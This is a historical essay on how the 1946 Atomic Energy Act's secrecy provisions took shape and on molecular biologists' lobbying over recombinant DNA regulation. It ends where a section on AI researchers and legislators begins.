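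Richard Hewlett, chief historian of the US Department of Energy, traced what became of this division in a study appended to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). The bill counted all theory and "all results capable of accomplishment" as basic science, but not the processes or techniques for accomplishing them. A physicist could have published that a certain reaction produces plutonium, but the commission could have withheld the plant's design.

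This line was hard to draw. One witness told the Senate committee in January 1946 that scientific knowledge and practical know-how "run into one another in indescribable confusion", according to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*. Secretary of War Patterson told the senators that the Espionage Act did not clearly stop a former government employee from talking about military information unless prosecutors could prove subversive intent. Nor, he said, did it cover military information that private citizens had discovered themselves. Both men testified before the Canadian arrests became news on 16 February, so the bill's secrecy clauses already faced some criticism by then.

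The arrests made things much worse. Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected the previous September with evidence of a spy ring, and the governments concerned had kept the case quiet for months. *Liminal 1946* (Wellerstein, 2013) reports that General Groves leaked it to the press. The story was very useful to him in a fight over secrecy that he had been losing, though the ring did not especially worry him, because he had kept the Canadians away from anything he thought really important.

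McMahon then called his committee into closed session to hear from Groves, Secretary of State James Byrnes and the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover. Groves, who most wanted a stricter bill, told the senators that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had passed information about the Manhattan Project to Soviet agents. May's fellow scientists were asking for more freedom to talk about their work at the time.

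The scientists' opponents were right that the Soviet Union had been spying on the project, even if Groves used the Canadian case for his own purposes. That December, an American codebreaker, Meredith Gardner, decrypted a 1944 Soviet cable that listed scientists at Los Alamos, which pointed to a more serious wartime leak than the Canadian one. Congress had passed the law by then, and the army kept the discovery secret.

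The committee rewrote the bill in April. It inserted the clause making defence the paramount objective and promised the civilian benefits only "so far as practicable". Section 9, "Dissemination of Information", became Section 10, "Control of Information". The committee stopped trying to separate basic science from technique and dropped free dissemination as the governing principle. One draft let the secretaries of war and the navy add their own rules on information about military uses. In the end the senators created a new legal category, Restricted Data.

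### Restricted Data

The 1946 Act defines Restricted Data as "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. It excludes only data the commission has decided it can publish "without adversely affecting the common defense and security".

Under ordinary military secrecy, a document was not classified until an officer read it, judged that its release would do harm and stamped it secret. The 1946 Act instead classified the whole subject of Restricted Data in advance, so nobody had to make that first decision. The commission could only remove information from the category. Officials later called such information "born classified".

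The second novelty was that the definition did not mention who had produced the information. If a university chemist in 1947 had worked out a cheaper way of separating uranium-235, without government money or access to government files, then on the broadest reading of the Act the method would have been Restricted Data as soon as the chemist thought of it. Quist points out that a private person could in theory create Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it, for lack of a security clearance.

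Congress protected atomic secrets by statute rather than leaving them to the president, who already classified other information by executive order. A statute binds every citizen, and the Energy Department's Office of Nuclear and National Security Information explains that Congress and the president wanted the stricter enforcement that a statute allows. Quist writes that the 1946 Act and its 1954 successor are the only American statutes that set up a programme to restrict the spread of information.

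Congress probably did not mean the Act to cover private citizens' own ideas. Wellerstein thinks its members hardly considered the question, because the same law gave the commission a monopoly on most nuclear technology and nearly everyone in the field worked for the government. In 1947 the Attorney General found "considerable indication" that Congress had meant to cover private work, but suggested an amendment to remove the doubt. Congress never acted on it. In 1965 a Justice Department lawyer told the commission that he would have expected Congress to say so plainly if it had intended anything so drastic.

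Wellerstein argues that the scientists ended up with much worse secrecy rules than those in the May–Johnson bill. That bill would have let the commission mark documents secret as the army and navy did, under the usual espionage laws. Congress instead set up a separate secrecy system for one technology, and he suspects this system is unconstitutional.

He is persuasive about the reach of the secrecy but too kind to the May–Johnson bill on punishment. That bill would have made any breach of the commission's security rules a crime. Under the 1946 Act, prosecutors had to show that whoever disclosed Restricted Data meant to harm the United States or help a foreign nation, or had reason to believe the disclosure would do so. The Attorney General also had to direct every prosecution. A physicist who talked carelessly was probably safer under the Act than he would have been under the bill, though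 the Act restricted far more of his subject.

Vannevar Bush, who had helped start the May–Johnson bill, had proposed a more liberal rule than the one Congress adopted. He sat on the Interim Committee, which planned postwar atomic policy in 1945, and according to its notes, he complained that the censorship provisions in the War Department's draft were too broad. Bush wanted the law to let scientists publish anything that did not endanger national security. The 1946 Act instead kept atomic information secret until the commission decided that releasing it posed no such danger.

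In the Act's section on information, Congress also told the commission that the spread of scientific and technical information "should be permitted and encouraged", because science depends on the free exchange of ideas and criticism. Wellerstein describes half of the Act as keeping the openness of the early McMahon bill and the other half as threatening prison and death. McMahon defended the contradiction by saying that the commission would have to look for a policy between the two extremes and that this would lead to rational discussion. Wellerstein finds this hope naive, and the text supports him because it specifies which aim should prevail when the two conflict.

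### Why the scientists did not fight the secrecy clauses

The scientists' associations that had stopped one bill in October 1945 did little to resist the rewriting of another in April 1946. Wellerstein explains that the movement had lost momentum, and that the scientists by then wanted any law that did not put the military in charge of everything. They had spent March fighting over the Vandenberg amendment and may have had little energy left to contest the definition of a term in section 10.

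Another explanation, from Quist, is that the war had accustomed academic scientists to secrecy. They had begun it themselves, with Szilard urging physicists to withhold papers on fission as early as February 1939. In 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to review such papers before journals printed them. One withheld paper showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and rejected it, so withholding the paper may have helped keep Germany from building a working reactor. People who remembered this could object to how the army managed secrets, but they could hardly oppose all secrecy in physics.

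The scientists' testimony also made a narrow secrecy law harder to write. They had told the senators that peaceful and military uses could not be separated, because a country that made plutonium for power was most of the way to a bomb. Senator Edwin Johnson, co-sponsor of the War Department's bill, noted in January 1946 that he could not recall any physicist disagreeing. The scientists meant this as an argument for international control. But if power plants and bombs depended on the same knowledge, a committee worried about spies had a reason to restrict information about both, and the Act's definition of Restricted Data covers both.

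### The votes

The Senate passed the amended bill on 1 June 1946 by voice vote, without recorded opposition. The House was much more hostile, and some conservatives called the bill a liberal plot to hand the secret of the bomb to the Soviet Union. As a result, senators who had disappointed the scientists in April now defended what was left of the scientists' bill. Representative Helen Gahagan Douglas, who sponsored it in the House, replied that the American lead in weapons could only be temporary, but that free research could keep the country ahead in science.

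According to the study for the House Committee on Government Operations, opponents proposed to forbid the release of any military information, to require a unanimous commission vote to remove anything from Restricted Data, and to return the whole Manhattan Project to the army for five more years. Most of these amendments failed on the floor or were dropped in the conference between the two chambers, usually by small margins. A motion to send the bill back to committee failed by nine votes.

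The bill's passage was less certain than the final House vote of 265 to 79 in July suggests. Two of the House's changes survived the conference committee. One required the FBI to investigate people before they saw Restricted Data, and the other raised the maximum penalty for espionage to death or life imprisonment. The enacted text allowed either sentence only if the jury recommended it and the offender had intended to injure the United States. The new Atomic Energy Commission took over from the army at the start of 1947.

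### Was the choice really between soldiers and civilians?

McMahon had presented the contest as one between military and civilian control. This framing was effective because Americans had long distrusted standing armies, and voters could take a side without knowing any physics. But the May–Johnson bill also provided for a commission, and a president who wanted civilians to run it could have appointed them.

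The 1946 Act left the armed forces with considerable influence. The director of the commission's Division of Military Application had to be a member of the armed forces, active or retired. The liaison committee created after the Vandenberg fight could appeal any decision it thought would harm the services to the secretaries of war and the navy, and either secretary could take the matter to the president. Someone who doubts that "civilian control" was the real issue can also point out that the civilians in charge were making bombs. McMahon's slogan may even have hurt the scientists, since a senator could vote for both civilian control and stricter secrecy and still appear to be on their side.

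This argument underrates how much the posts mattered. Under the May–Johnson bill, officers could have run the agency day to day with only part-time commissioners above them. The 1946 Act barred commissioners from any other employment, so in practice a serving officer could not be a commissioner. It also exempted only one job, director of the weapons division, from the old laws against officers holding civil posts. In his letter, Truman traced the principle behind those laws to 1870. The May–Johnson bill would have made an exception to that principle at the top of the agency.

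Custody of the weapons was another real difference for a time. The President and the Bomb reports that under Truman the commission kept almost the entire stockpile, because the administration feared that the military might use the weapons too soon. From Eisenhower's presidency onward the armed forces held nearly all of them, though they still needed the president's authority to use one. Congress had let the president direct the commission to hand weapons over, so civilian custody lasted only as long as presidents wanted it.

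The first chairman's experience suggests how limited the scientists' victory was. Truman appointed David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency and hoped for a fairly liberal approach to nuclear technology. He was close to the kind of commissioner the movement had wanted. But he had powerful enemies in Congress and the military, and he worked under a statute that put security first. In Wellerstein's judgement, he ended up doing almost the opposite of what he had intended.

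### The Act's later effects

The new secrecy soon affected Britain and Canada, which had both contributed people and technology to the Manhattan Project. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1943 and 1944 to keep cooperating, but the 1946 Act made exceptions only for international agreements made after it became law and approved by Congress, so the wartime agreements did not qualify. The Senate had never seen the 1943 agreement, and the American copy of the 1944 one was lost among Roosevelt's papers. McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no McMahon Act if the senators had known of the 1943 agreement. By then, resentment of the law had helped lead Britain to build its own bomb. Congress did not permit full cooperation again until 1958.

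The scientists had hoped that American openness would make it easier to reach agreement with other countries. Instead, a law that carried their political allies' names cut off the country's closest partners, partly because those who wrote it did not know what their own government had promised.

At home, the commission inherited hundreds of thousands of wartime documents, all of them Restricted Data that it had to review before release. It released little for more than a year. In August 1948, under pressure from scientists in its laboratories, the commission declassified large areas of physics and biology, but not the fission process, weapons or the properties of elements heavier than thorium. Unclassified work on uranium, plutonium or reactors therefore remained practically impossible.

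The commission could also pressure publishers. In March 1950 *Scientific American* was about to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos. As Quist recounts, the magazine cut several sentences at the commission's request and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

Companies eventually won some of the access that scientists had failed to get. By 1953 private industry wanted to build reactors, and the Eisenhower administration wanted to promote peaceful uses of atomic energy abroad. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 replaced the 1946 Act and let companies see Restricted Data if they followed the commission's security rules. It also relaxed the commission's test for releasing information, from no harm to the country's security to no "undue risk". But Congress left the definition of Restricted Data almost unchanged.

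In 1979 the government used this authority to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. A federal court granted a preliminary injunction, but the government dropped the case after essentially the same information appeared elsewhere. This is the only time the government has gone to court to control Restricted Data held by a private party that would not comply. The authority remained in force, and in 2001 the Secretary of Energy declared that some privately developed information about separating isotopes with lasers was Restricted Data.

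### A bill can keep its name and change its contents

The law that Truman signed in August 1946 had the same sponsor, Senate number and popular name as McMahon's December 1945 bill, but the section on spreading information had become a section on controlling it. Someone who endorsed S. 1717 in January and didn't follow the later changes could have celebrated its passage without knowing this. A campaign can win its main demand in this way and still lose the clauses that made the demand important.

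It was still reasonable for the atomic scientists to keep supporting the bill in July. The House had considered five more years of army control and had come within nine votes of sending the bill back to committee. If the scientists had also opposed the bill, for their own reasons, they might have left the army in charge for longer and still faced a secrecy law.

The scientists had more room to bargain in March and April. They knew how much military influence they would tolerate, and they had the Vandenberg amendment reworded when it exceeded that limit. They seem to have set no similar limit for secrecy. AI researchers who back a bill because it would create a safety agency or require testing could decide early which changes would make them withdraw their support, such as changes to the rules on publishing test results or to pre-emption of state law.

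Definitions need particular care because they can outlast the circumstances in which Congress wrote them. When Congress defined Restricted Data, the government owned almost all the plants, laboratories and material to which the definition could apply. By 1960 American companies wanted to develop gas centrifuges for enriching uranium, partly because European firms had already made progress with them. The commission had to work out whether the 1946 definition covered research that it had neither paid for nor seen.

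## Scientists defending their own freedom: recombinant DNA and Congress

The atomic scientists wanted a different law from the one the War Department had written. Thirty years later, many molecular biologists asked Congress for a law that would protect their laboratories from town councils. They worked to stop the leading Senate bill when it gave outsiders real power over those laboratories. This episode is the best evidence for the view that scientists lobby mainly to keep control of their own work. The biologists had raised the alarm about recombinant DNA and supplied most of the safety rules, but they objected when elected officials proposed to share in enforcing them. They also began to say the danger was exaggerated just as their universities were applying for patents.

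### What the biologists feared

Paul Berg's cancelled experiment with a monkey virus had worried only a few people. The worry spread in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire, where Herbert Boyer described an enzyme that could help join DNA from different sources. Two researchers asked for a discussion of the hazards. On the last morning, the remaining participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem, and they also voted to publish their request.

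According to Fredrickson, one group of biologists thought that a foreign gene might make a bacterium produce a poison, make it more infectious, or spread from it into a plant or animal. *E. coli* was a worrying host because it can exchange DNA with other gut bacteria. Scientists could not measure the hazard because people were afraid to do the experiments that could have settled the question.

The Academy put Berg in charge. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues, including Boyer, Stanley Cohen and James Watson, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to the carriers that move genes into bacteria. They also asked the NIH to write guidelines and called for an international meeting.

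Berg was concerned because scientists kept telephoning him for materials and he found that some had not thought about the risks of what they planned, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025). He looked for a precedent in Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt about the bomb and in the 1967 treaty that keeps weapons of mass destruction out of space, but found that neither fitted. Researchers around the world observed the pause even though a few months could decide who made a discovery in their field, a sacrifice that self-interest does not easily explain.

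### Asilomar

Berg also chose the participants for the Asilomar conference of February 1975. About 90 were Americans and 60 came from 12 other countries. Nearly all were leading molecular biologists. The 16 journalists who attended agreed to publish nothing until the conference ended.

The organisers treated recombinant DNA as a question of laboratory safety. One of them, the NIH biochemist Maxine Singer, defended this choice in a talk reprinted in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977). She agreed that scientists and the public should consider the moral questions about future uses, but in a broader setting with more participants.

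Some biologists wanted the public involved at once. On the third day of the conference, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, an activist group of scientists. The signers, who were bacterial geneticists and molecular biologists, did not believe their own profession was "capable of wisely regulating this development alone" and wanted the pause to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

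An evening with a panel of lawyers had more effect. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained how a researcher might be liable if their organism injured someone, and said the secretary of labor might even have the final say over laboratory rules. Fredrickson writes that the scientists then resolved to "close ranks" and show that they could finish what they had begun.

The organisers spent the night drafting a statement matching each type of experiment to a level of precaution. It relied on both sealed laboratories and "biological containment", the use of bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. At noon the next day only four or five people voted against it. They included Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who had warned earlier in the week about recommendations "crystallizing into legislation". The agreement restricted the scientists who made it, although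 fear of outside control had helped to produce it.

### Safety rules with a gap

The NIH's new advisory committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the next day, and Fredrickson issued the full NIH guidelines on 23 June 1976. They banned the experiments that seemed most dangerous and sorted the rest into four levels of containment. The lowest, P-1, required only ordinary good laboratory practice. P-3 required air locks, limited access and safety cabinets with curtains of flowing air. According to Time, workers in a P-4 laboratory could reach their material only through gloves attached to sealed cabinets.

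A researcher who broke the rules could lose an NIH grant, but this penalty did not apply to private companies. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* explains that Fredrickson preferred guidelines to a law because scientists would accept them more readily and the NIH could revise them as knowledge grew.

Critics also disliked who had written the rules. In *Dealing With Experts*, an article in Science for the People's magazine, Park and Thacher (1977) complained that most panel members were scientists who already used the technique or planned to. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that the NIH would be regulating research it also funded. Singer partly agreed. She told Congress that private laboratories urgently needed regulation, but that a sponsor of research was the wrong body to provide it.

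In March 1977 Fredrickson asked Congress for a law covering all recombinant DNA work. A committee of federal agencies that he chaired had found no existing law that clearly did. In testimony published in the House Subcommittee on Health and the Environment's *Bills H.R. 4759, H.R. 3191 and H.R. 4232* (1977), he recommended that the government register projects, license laboratories and set one national standard that would override state and local laws. The national standard mattered most to the universities, because of what had happened in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

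### Cambridge and the case for one national rule

Harvard planned to build a P-3 laboratory, and the mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, enjoyed fighting Harvard. The city council held a televised hearing on the day the NIH issued its guidelines. According to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015), the council debated a total ban on recombinant DNA work. At a calmer meeting two weeks later, it voted for a three-month halt and a review board of local residents. It later extended the halt by four months.

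The board's members included a nurse, a social worker, two physicians, an engineer and a businessman. They visited laboratories, heard at least 75 hours of testimony and staged a debate between the Nobel laureates David Baltimore, who supported the research, and George Wald, who opposed it. They then recommended letting the work resume with a few precautions beyond the NIH's, such as a citywide biohazards committee and checks for escaping organisms. Singer praised their report and said it should quiet doubts about whether lay people could handle complex technical questions.

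Many Harvard biologists were less impressed. They had lost seven months while their rivals kept working. *Red Tape and DNA*, Chira's article in The Harvard Crimson, reports that researchers at the University of California made a discovery in the spring of 1977 that a Harvard laboratory said it could have pursued without the ban. The discovery was probably the cloning of the rat insulin gene, an important step towards making human insulin in bacteria.

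Ann Arbor, San Diego, Princeton and other places were starting their own debates. The New York legislature passed a restrictive bill, but Governor Hugh Carey vetoed it in the summer of 1977 after Norton Zinder, one of the Asilomar organisers, and other biologists lobbied heavily against it. Berg travelled around the country to argue against such measures. When a California legislator implied that Berg supported a bill there, Berg wrote back that he was "unalterably opposed" to it.

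At a National Academy of Sciences forum in March 1977, Park and Thacher noticed that some academic scientists and drug companies that had fought any legal control now favoured a federal law, because it could protect them from regulation by towns like Cambridge. At Asilomar, Lederberg had feared legislation, but on 8 April he wrote to Senator Edward Kennedy from Stanford University Medical Center (1977) to object that Kennedy's bill did too little to override local law. He argued that the question of reasonable safety standards would remain "indeterminate" if every locality reopened the debate.

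The shift supports the critics' view. The biologists had seen a federal law as a threat to research when the alternative was self-regulation, but found it attractive once the alternative was regulation by a city council. They also had a respectable argument that, because bacteria can spread beyond a city, a patchwork of local rules might make nobody safer. But this argument applied only weakly to Cambridge, which had added its own precautions to the national ones.

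### The bills

Distillations counts 16 bills by 1978, while the National Library of Medicine counts at least 12 introduced between 1976 and 1979. The two may differ in how they count companion bills, which have matching texts in each chamber. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982), a briefing for Congress, describes bills ranging from licensing schemes to a complete halt pending a risk assessment. One House bill would have made institutions liable for an accident even if they had followed every rule.

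The two most important bills began as attempts to carry out the recommendations of Fredrickson's committee. Kennedy introduced S. 1217 on 1 April 1977 on behalf of the Carter administration. Under its first version, the secretary of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW), the department that contained the NIH, would set standards, license laboratories and send inspectors. Kennedy was already asking whether people from outside biomedical research should help make the decisions.

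His committee's version, finished in July, took the job away from HEW, which the committee thought unsuitable because the NIH financed so much of the research. It created an independent national commission of eleven members, six of them non-biologists, with about 50 federal inspectors. The commission could revoke a laboratory's licence or fine scientists up to $10,000 a day for each violation, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an editorial that took the biologists' side.

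The U.S. House of Representatives' *Recombinant DNA Act* (1977), which Representative Paul Rogers of Florida introduced on 20 June, would have left HEW in charge. Local biohazards committees, with a third of their members from outside the institution, would have handled much of the daily supervision. A committee member or official who knowingly revealed confidential data, including a research design, could have gone to prison for up to a year. In contrast, the bill that the atomic scientists fought would have punished the scientists themselves for talking about their work.

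In February 1978 Rogers and Harley Staggers, who chaired the full House committee, replaced this bill with the simpler two-year measure.

| Bill | Who would regulate | Main means of enforcement | Stricter state or local rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy's S. 1217 as introduced, April 1977 | HEW | Licences, registration of projects, inspections | Overridden, but HEW had to exempt a local rule at least as strict as the federal one |
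| S. 1217 as rewritten, July 1977 | National commission of eleven | Licences, inspectors, daily fines | Allowed |
| Rogers's H.R. 7897, June 1977 | HEW, with local committees | Inspections, much of the supervision local | Allowed only if necessary to protect health or the environment |
| Staggers and Rogers's H.R. 11192, February 1978 | HEW, for two years | Loss of grants, $5,000 civil penalty, court orders | Same test as in H.R. 7897 |

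All of these bills would have kept the NIH guidelines as the starting point for safety. Zimmerman, who worked on the House bills, wrote that nobody in Congress had proposed anything else. The fight was therefore more about who would check on biologists, and whether a town could require stricter precautions, than about how carefully biologists should work.

### How the biologists lobbied

Harlyn Halvorson, a biologist at Brandeis University, organised much of the opposition to Kennedy's version. He had just finished a term as president of the American Society for Microbiology, and he brought together more than two dozen scientific groups, including the Genetics Society of America and the Association of American Medical Colleges. They agreed that HEW should hold the authority, that its secretary should be able to change the standards, and that local committees with a substantial number of researchers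 should do much of the supervision. The House bill met most of these conditions.

Halvorson's group complained to Kennedy in person that his commission would be an expensive new bureaucracy and that his bill gave too much authority to lay people. But Halvorson was willing to accept a law. Fredrickson, who thought him very effective, agreed that a moderate law would help. Others in the universities preferred delay. In August 1977 one of their lobbyists told a reporter he hoped the Senate would leave the bill to fester over the summer recess.

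The Gordon Conference, where the public warnings had begun in 1973, met again in June 1977. There, 137 participants signed a letter to Congress opposing Kennedy's bill, and a majority said that biologists had exaggerated the hazards. Some opponents used extravagant language. A senior biologist told Reason magazine that the bill smacked of Lysenkoism, the doctrine that Stalin's government had enforced by persecuting geneticists. Zinder urged senators to remember how churches and states had tried to control thought. The bill provided for licensing laboratories and inspecting their bacteria, but it did not address what biologists could believe or publish.

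Berg made a more serious version of the same complaint when he told Congress that attempts to govern the content and methods of research would "stultify the creativity and initiative" that had produced recombinant DNA and would discourage young scientists from entering the field. Licensing can slow work in this way even when it forbids nothing. Singer reported in 1977 that the guidelines alone had already delayed experiments, though she thought the delay was useful because it gave people time to evaluate results.

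Harvard concentrated on pre-emption. Harvard and two other universities formed a loose group called the Friends of DNA, which sent a newsletter to about 75 universities and hired a lobbyist, Nan Nixon. When an amendment weakened the override clause in Rogers's first bill, Harvard withdrew its support. Staggers then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement. According to Chira, congressional staff found procedural mistakes in the draft, and Rogers produced another bill, which restored the strong clause.

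The House clause was a compromise. A city could apply to HEW for permission to keep a stricter rule, but it would have to show that the rule was necessary. Chira's *Playing to Win* quotes a congressional aide who still called it "the Harvard bill in dressed-up form". House staff described the university's lobbying as arrogant and aggressive, and Harvard's administrators replied that it was nothing unusual.

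### The evidence that the risk was smaller

Meanwhile the biologists were lowering their estimate of the hazard. Most of them worked with a single strain of *E. coli*, K-12, which laboratories had been growing since the 1920s. At Asilomar the British microbiologists Ephraim Anderson and William Smith had already presented experiments suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass its gene carriers to other gut bacteria. In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease reviewed the evidence on the strain at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts. They concluded that K-12 could not establish itself in a healthy human gut, and that adding foreign DNA was very unlikely to make it dangerous.

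This was good news about the most common experiments. Johnson estimates that about 80 per cent of studies used K-12. But the experts at Falmouth reviewed evidence they already had, and their main conclusion did not cover other host organisms.

In February 1978 Berg drafted a sequel to his 1974 letter. He wrote that more than 250 studies had given no sign of harm to people or the environment, and he cited evidence that some of the DNA combinations biologists had thought were new could occur naturally. The absence of accidents was reassuring, but it was a weak test of safety because most of those studies were designed to learn about genes and were done under containment. A dangerous organism that never left the laboratory might have gone unnoticed.

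Singer had been more cautious in March 1977. She said biologists still did not know whether recombinant DNA could produce hazardous organisms, apart from certain experiments with toxins and antibiotic resistance. Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, complained in 1978 that the NIH was preparing to weaken its guidelines without a programme to measure the risk. Johnson's chronology supports him, showing that the NIH published its proposed plan for such a programme in April 1979, three months after the looser guidelines took effect.

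Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, is the best example of an honest change of mind. In 1974 he replied to Berg's letter with a 16-page memorandum asking for tighter restrictions, and he stopped some of his own experiments. He later helped supply the evidence for relaxing the rules, which he set out in a long letter to Fredrickson in April 1977 and circulated to others. His earlier caution makes it hard to dismiss him as someone who had always wanted the rules removed.

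### A broken rule in San Francisco

The argument for trusting biologists to police themselves became weaker that autumn. Early in 1977 Axel Ullrich and his colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), had cloned the rat insulin gene using a carrier that the NIH's advisory committee had approved but its director had not yet certified. They learned of the mistake on 1 March. After the head of the laboratory, William Rutter, consulted an NIH deputy director, Ullrich destroyed the bacteria. He then repeated the work with a certified carrier, and on 23 May the university announced the success without mentioning the first attempt.

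Fredrickson found out only when a reporter from the journal *Science* telephoned the NIH. Senator Adlai Stevenson III, who chaired a subcommittee on science, questioned Rutter, Boyer and Fredrickson at a hearing on 8 November. He asked why the university's biosafety committee had taken months to learn of the breach and why its report to the NIH was so thin. He warned the scientists that if Congress now passed a law, their actions would have brought it on their whole profession.

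The breach probably endangered nobody, since certification was the only step missing and the first carrier was, if anything, safer than the one Ullrich used next. But the NIH had relied on researchers to report their own mistakes, and some of the most prominent in the field had kept quiet about one. Separately, Boyer's laboratory had not filed the usual safety agreement with the NIH for an experiment that made a small human hormone in bacteria, because the company Genentech had paid for the experiment.

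Fredrickson left the hearing convinced that it was futile to rely on scientists' good behaviour alone. He thought that unless the government got a mild law with pre-emption within six months, it would have to give up on self-regulation. Early the next year he endorsed the two-year House bill as the most promising proposal so far.

### No law, and looser guidelines

None of the bills reached a vote in either chamber. Kennedy's bill cleared its committee in July 1977, but in October Senator Robert Byrd, the majority leader, had it set aside on the Senate's calendar. Two House committees reported the Staggers and Rogers bill in the spring of 1978, but it went no further.

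Zimmerman blamed the legislation's failure on a flood of amendments about small procedural details and on vocal scientists who did not understand administrative law. The National Library of Medicine's account emphasizes divisions in Congress, where some members wanted strict penalties and others trusted scientists or preferred to leave the matter to local governments. Pre-emption made these divisions hard to resolve, because Harvard insisted on a strong override clause, while environmental groups and Kennedy opposed one. According to Distillations, Kennedy finally withdrew support for his own bill amid opposition from scientists.

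Before then he had tried to bypass Congress. In May 1978 Kennedy and Stevenson asked HEW to apply the guidelines to everyone under section 361 of the Public Health Service Act, a power meant for controlling communicable disease. HEW declined, saying its lawyers feared this would exceed its authority. The official who signed the reply, Hale Champion, had been Harvard's financial vice president. Berg had considered the same solution. In one of the alternative endings to his 1978 draft letter, which he never published, he proposed using section 361 to enforce the guidelines on industry.

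The NIH relaxed its rules in December 1978, mainly for work with *E. coli*, and added 14 members to its advisory committee, six of them non-biologists. The secretary of HEW had asked for more lay members, and Fredrickson agreed with misgivings. He later decided they had helped calm the dispute, much as the Cambridge board had. In 1980 and 1981 the NIH loosened the rules several more times, until most work with the K-12 strain was exempt.

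In 1981, Baltimore and another biologist, Allan Campbell, proposed turning what was left of the guidelines into a voluntary code without penalties. Distillations reports that the guidelines became voluntary that year, but Johnson's more detailed record shows that in February 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a different plan, which kept them binding on institutions with NIH funding.

Congress never made the guidelines binding on private companies, though most followed them voluntarily. Even a 1980 bill that would only have required companies to notify the government of their work got no action. Cambridge and several other cities and states kept their own rules, so the biologists did not get the national law overriding such rules that many of them had wanted in 1977.

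### Patents and companies

While the bills were before Congress, recombinant DNA was becoming valuable. Boyer helped found Genentech in 1976. That June, shortly before the guidelines came out, Stanford and the University of California asked the NIH to review its policy on patents for recombinant DNA inventions made with public money. By 1978 Congress had taken up the question of who should own such inventions, and Fredrickson (1978) discussed it before a Senate subcommittee on monopoly in *Statement on Patent Policy*. In June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that inventors could patent living organisms made by genetic engineering. Four months later Genentech's shares doubled in value on their first day of trading.

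Patent officials watched the bills closely. In the spring of 1977, Latker, HEW's patent counsel, sent Kennedy's bill to university patent offices. He warned in *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements* that compulsory registration would give the government every research plan without reliable protection from disclosure. That August, a patent administrator asked Latker for news of the legislation because he and his colleagues wanted to "do our lobbying bit where it is needed" (Fornell, 1977, *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker*). Rogers's bill included penalties for disclosure, which would have met much of Latker's concern.

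Commercial interest explains the fight against Kennedy's bill less well than it first appears. Wald charged that some pioneers of recombinant DNA sat on the boards of companies that hoped to profit from it, but few biologists had a stake in a company in 1977. Drug firms were used to federal inspectors, and some thought they could meet federal rules more easily than other laboratories could. Most academic biologists stood to lose publications, priority and the freedom to follow an idea. Park and Thacher thought these incentives were enough to make a researcher too optimistic about the hazards.

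### Self-interest or a change of mind

Susan Wright's history *Molecular Politics* (1994) is the fullest version of the critical reading. Its chapter "Defusing the Controversy" treats the risk meetings at Falmouth and elsewhere as politics as well as science, and is followed by one on "Derailing Legislation". Wright herself had raised the first objections to a recombinant DNA laboratory at the University of Michigan. Fredrickson, the main author of the sympathetic reading, ran the agency whose rules were in question. In his view, scientists had risked their freedom by speaking up and then had to defend it against fears that the evidence no longer supported.

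The biologists' behaviour between 1973 and 1975 supports Fredrickson's view. They published a warning that almost nobody outside the field would have thought to give, and they stopped experiments they badly wanted to do. The rules that followed remained strict until the end of 1978, well after many of the biologists had decided that the danger was small. Recombinant DNA research has produced no new epidemic germ in the decades since, but Fredrickson himself thought it unfair to judge Asilomar by this, because nobody there could have known it. The same caution applies to the lobbying of 1977.

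The critics have the stronger argument about the bills. New evidence about K-12 was a reason to relax the safety rules for K-12, but it had little bearing on whether non-biologists should sit on a commission or whether Cambridge could add a precaution of its own, the provisions that the biologists fought hardest. If the biologists had been worried only about rigid or outdated standards, a bill that let HEW revise the guidelines would have satisfied them. Such a bill did satisfy Halvorson and Fredrickson. Others, including Berg, thought by 1978 that no new law was needed, even though the guidelines still did not bind private companies.

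Neither reading requires anyone to have lied, since a biologist could sincerely believe that the hazard was small and also find that belief convenient. In 1973, at an earlier meeting at Asilomar, the Yale virologist Francis Black had argued that safety precautions would slow cancer research, and that the lives this research could save might justify even five or ten deaths. Watson replied that he could not accept those deaths so easily, since the victims might have nothing to do with the work. Yi, writing for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference, uses Black's remark to show that some scientists were weighing the drawbacks of caution from the beginning.

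Luis Campos, the historian who organised a commemorative meeting at Asilomar in 2025, told Distillations that people should remember how unsettled the science was in 1975, when well-trained scientists disagreed and kept changing their positions. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) pairs the 1975 conference, which individual scientists organised, with the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between governments that came into force a month later. In 1982 the NIH's advisory committee decided not to ban weapons work in the guidelines because the treaty already banned it.

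*Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) argues that the local regulations Harvard had lobbied to override enabled the commercial biotechnology industry to operate around Boston, which now has the densest cluster of such companies in the world. The region's universities and hospitals would have attracted companies under many kinds of rules, so the regulations do not fully explain the cluster. But local control, which the biologists had expected to cripple their research, did not prevent Cambridge from becoming the centre of the industry that grew out of that research.

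## What AI researchers have asked of legislators

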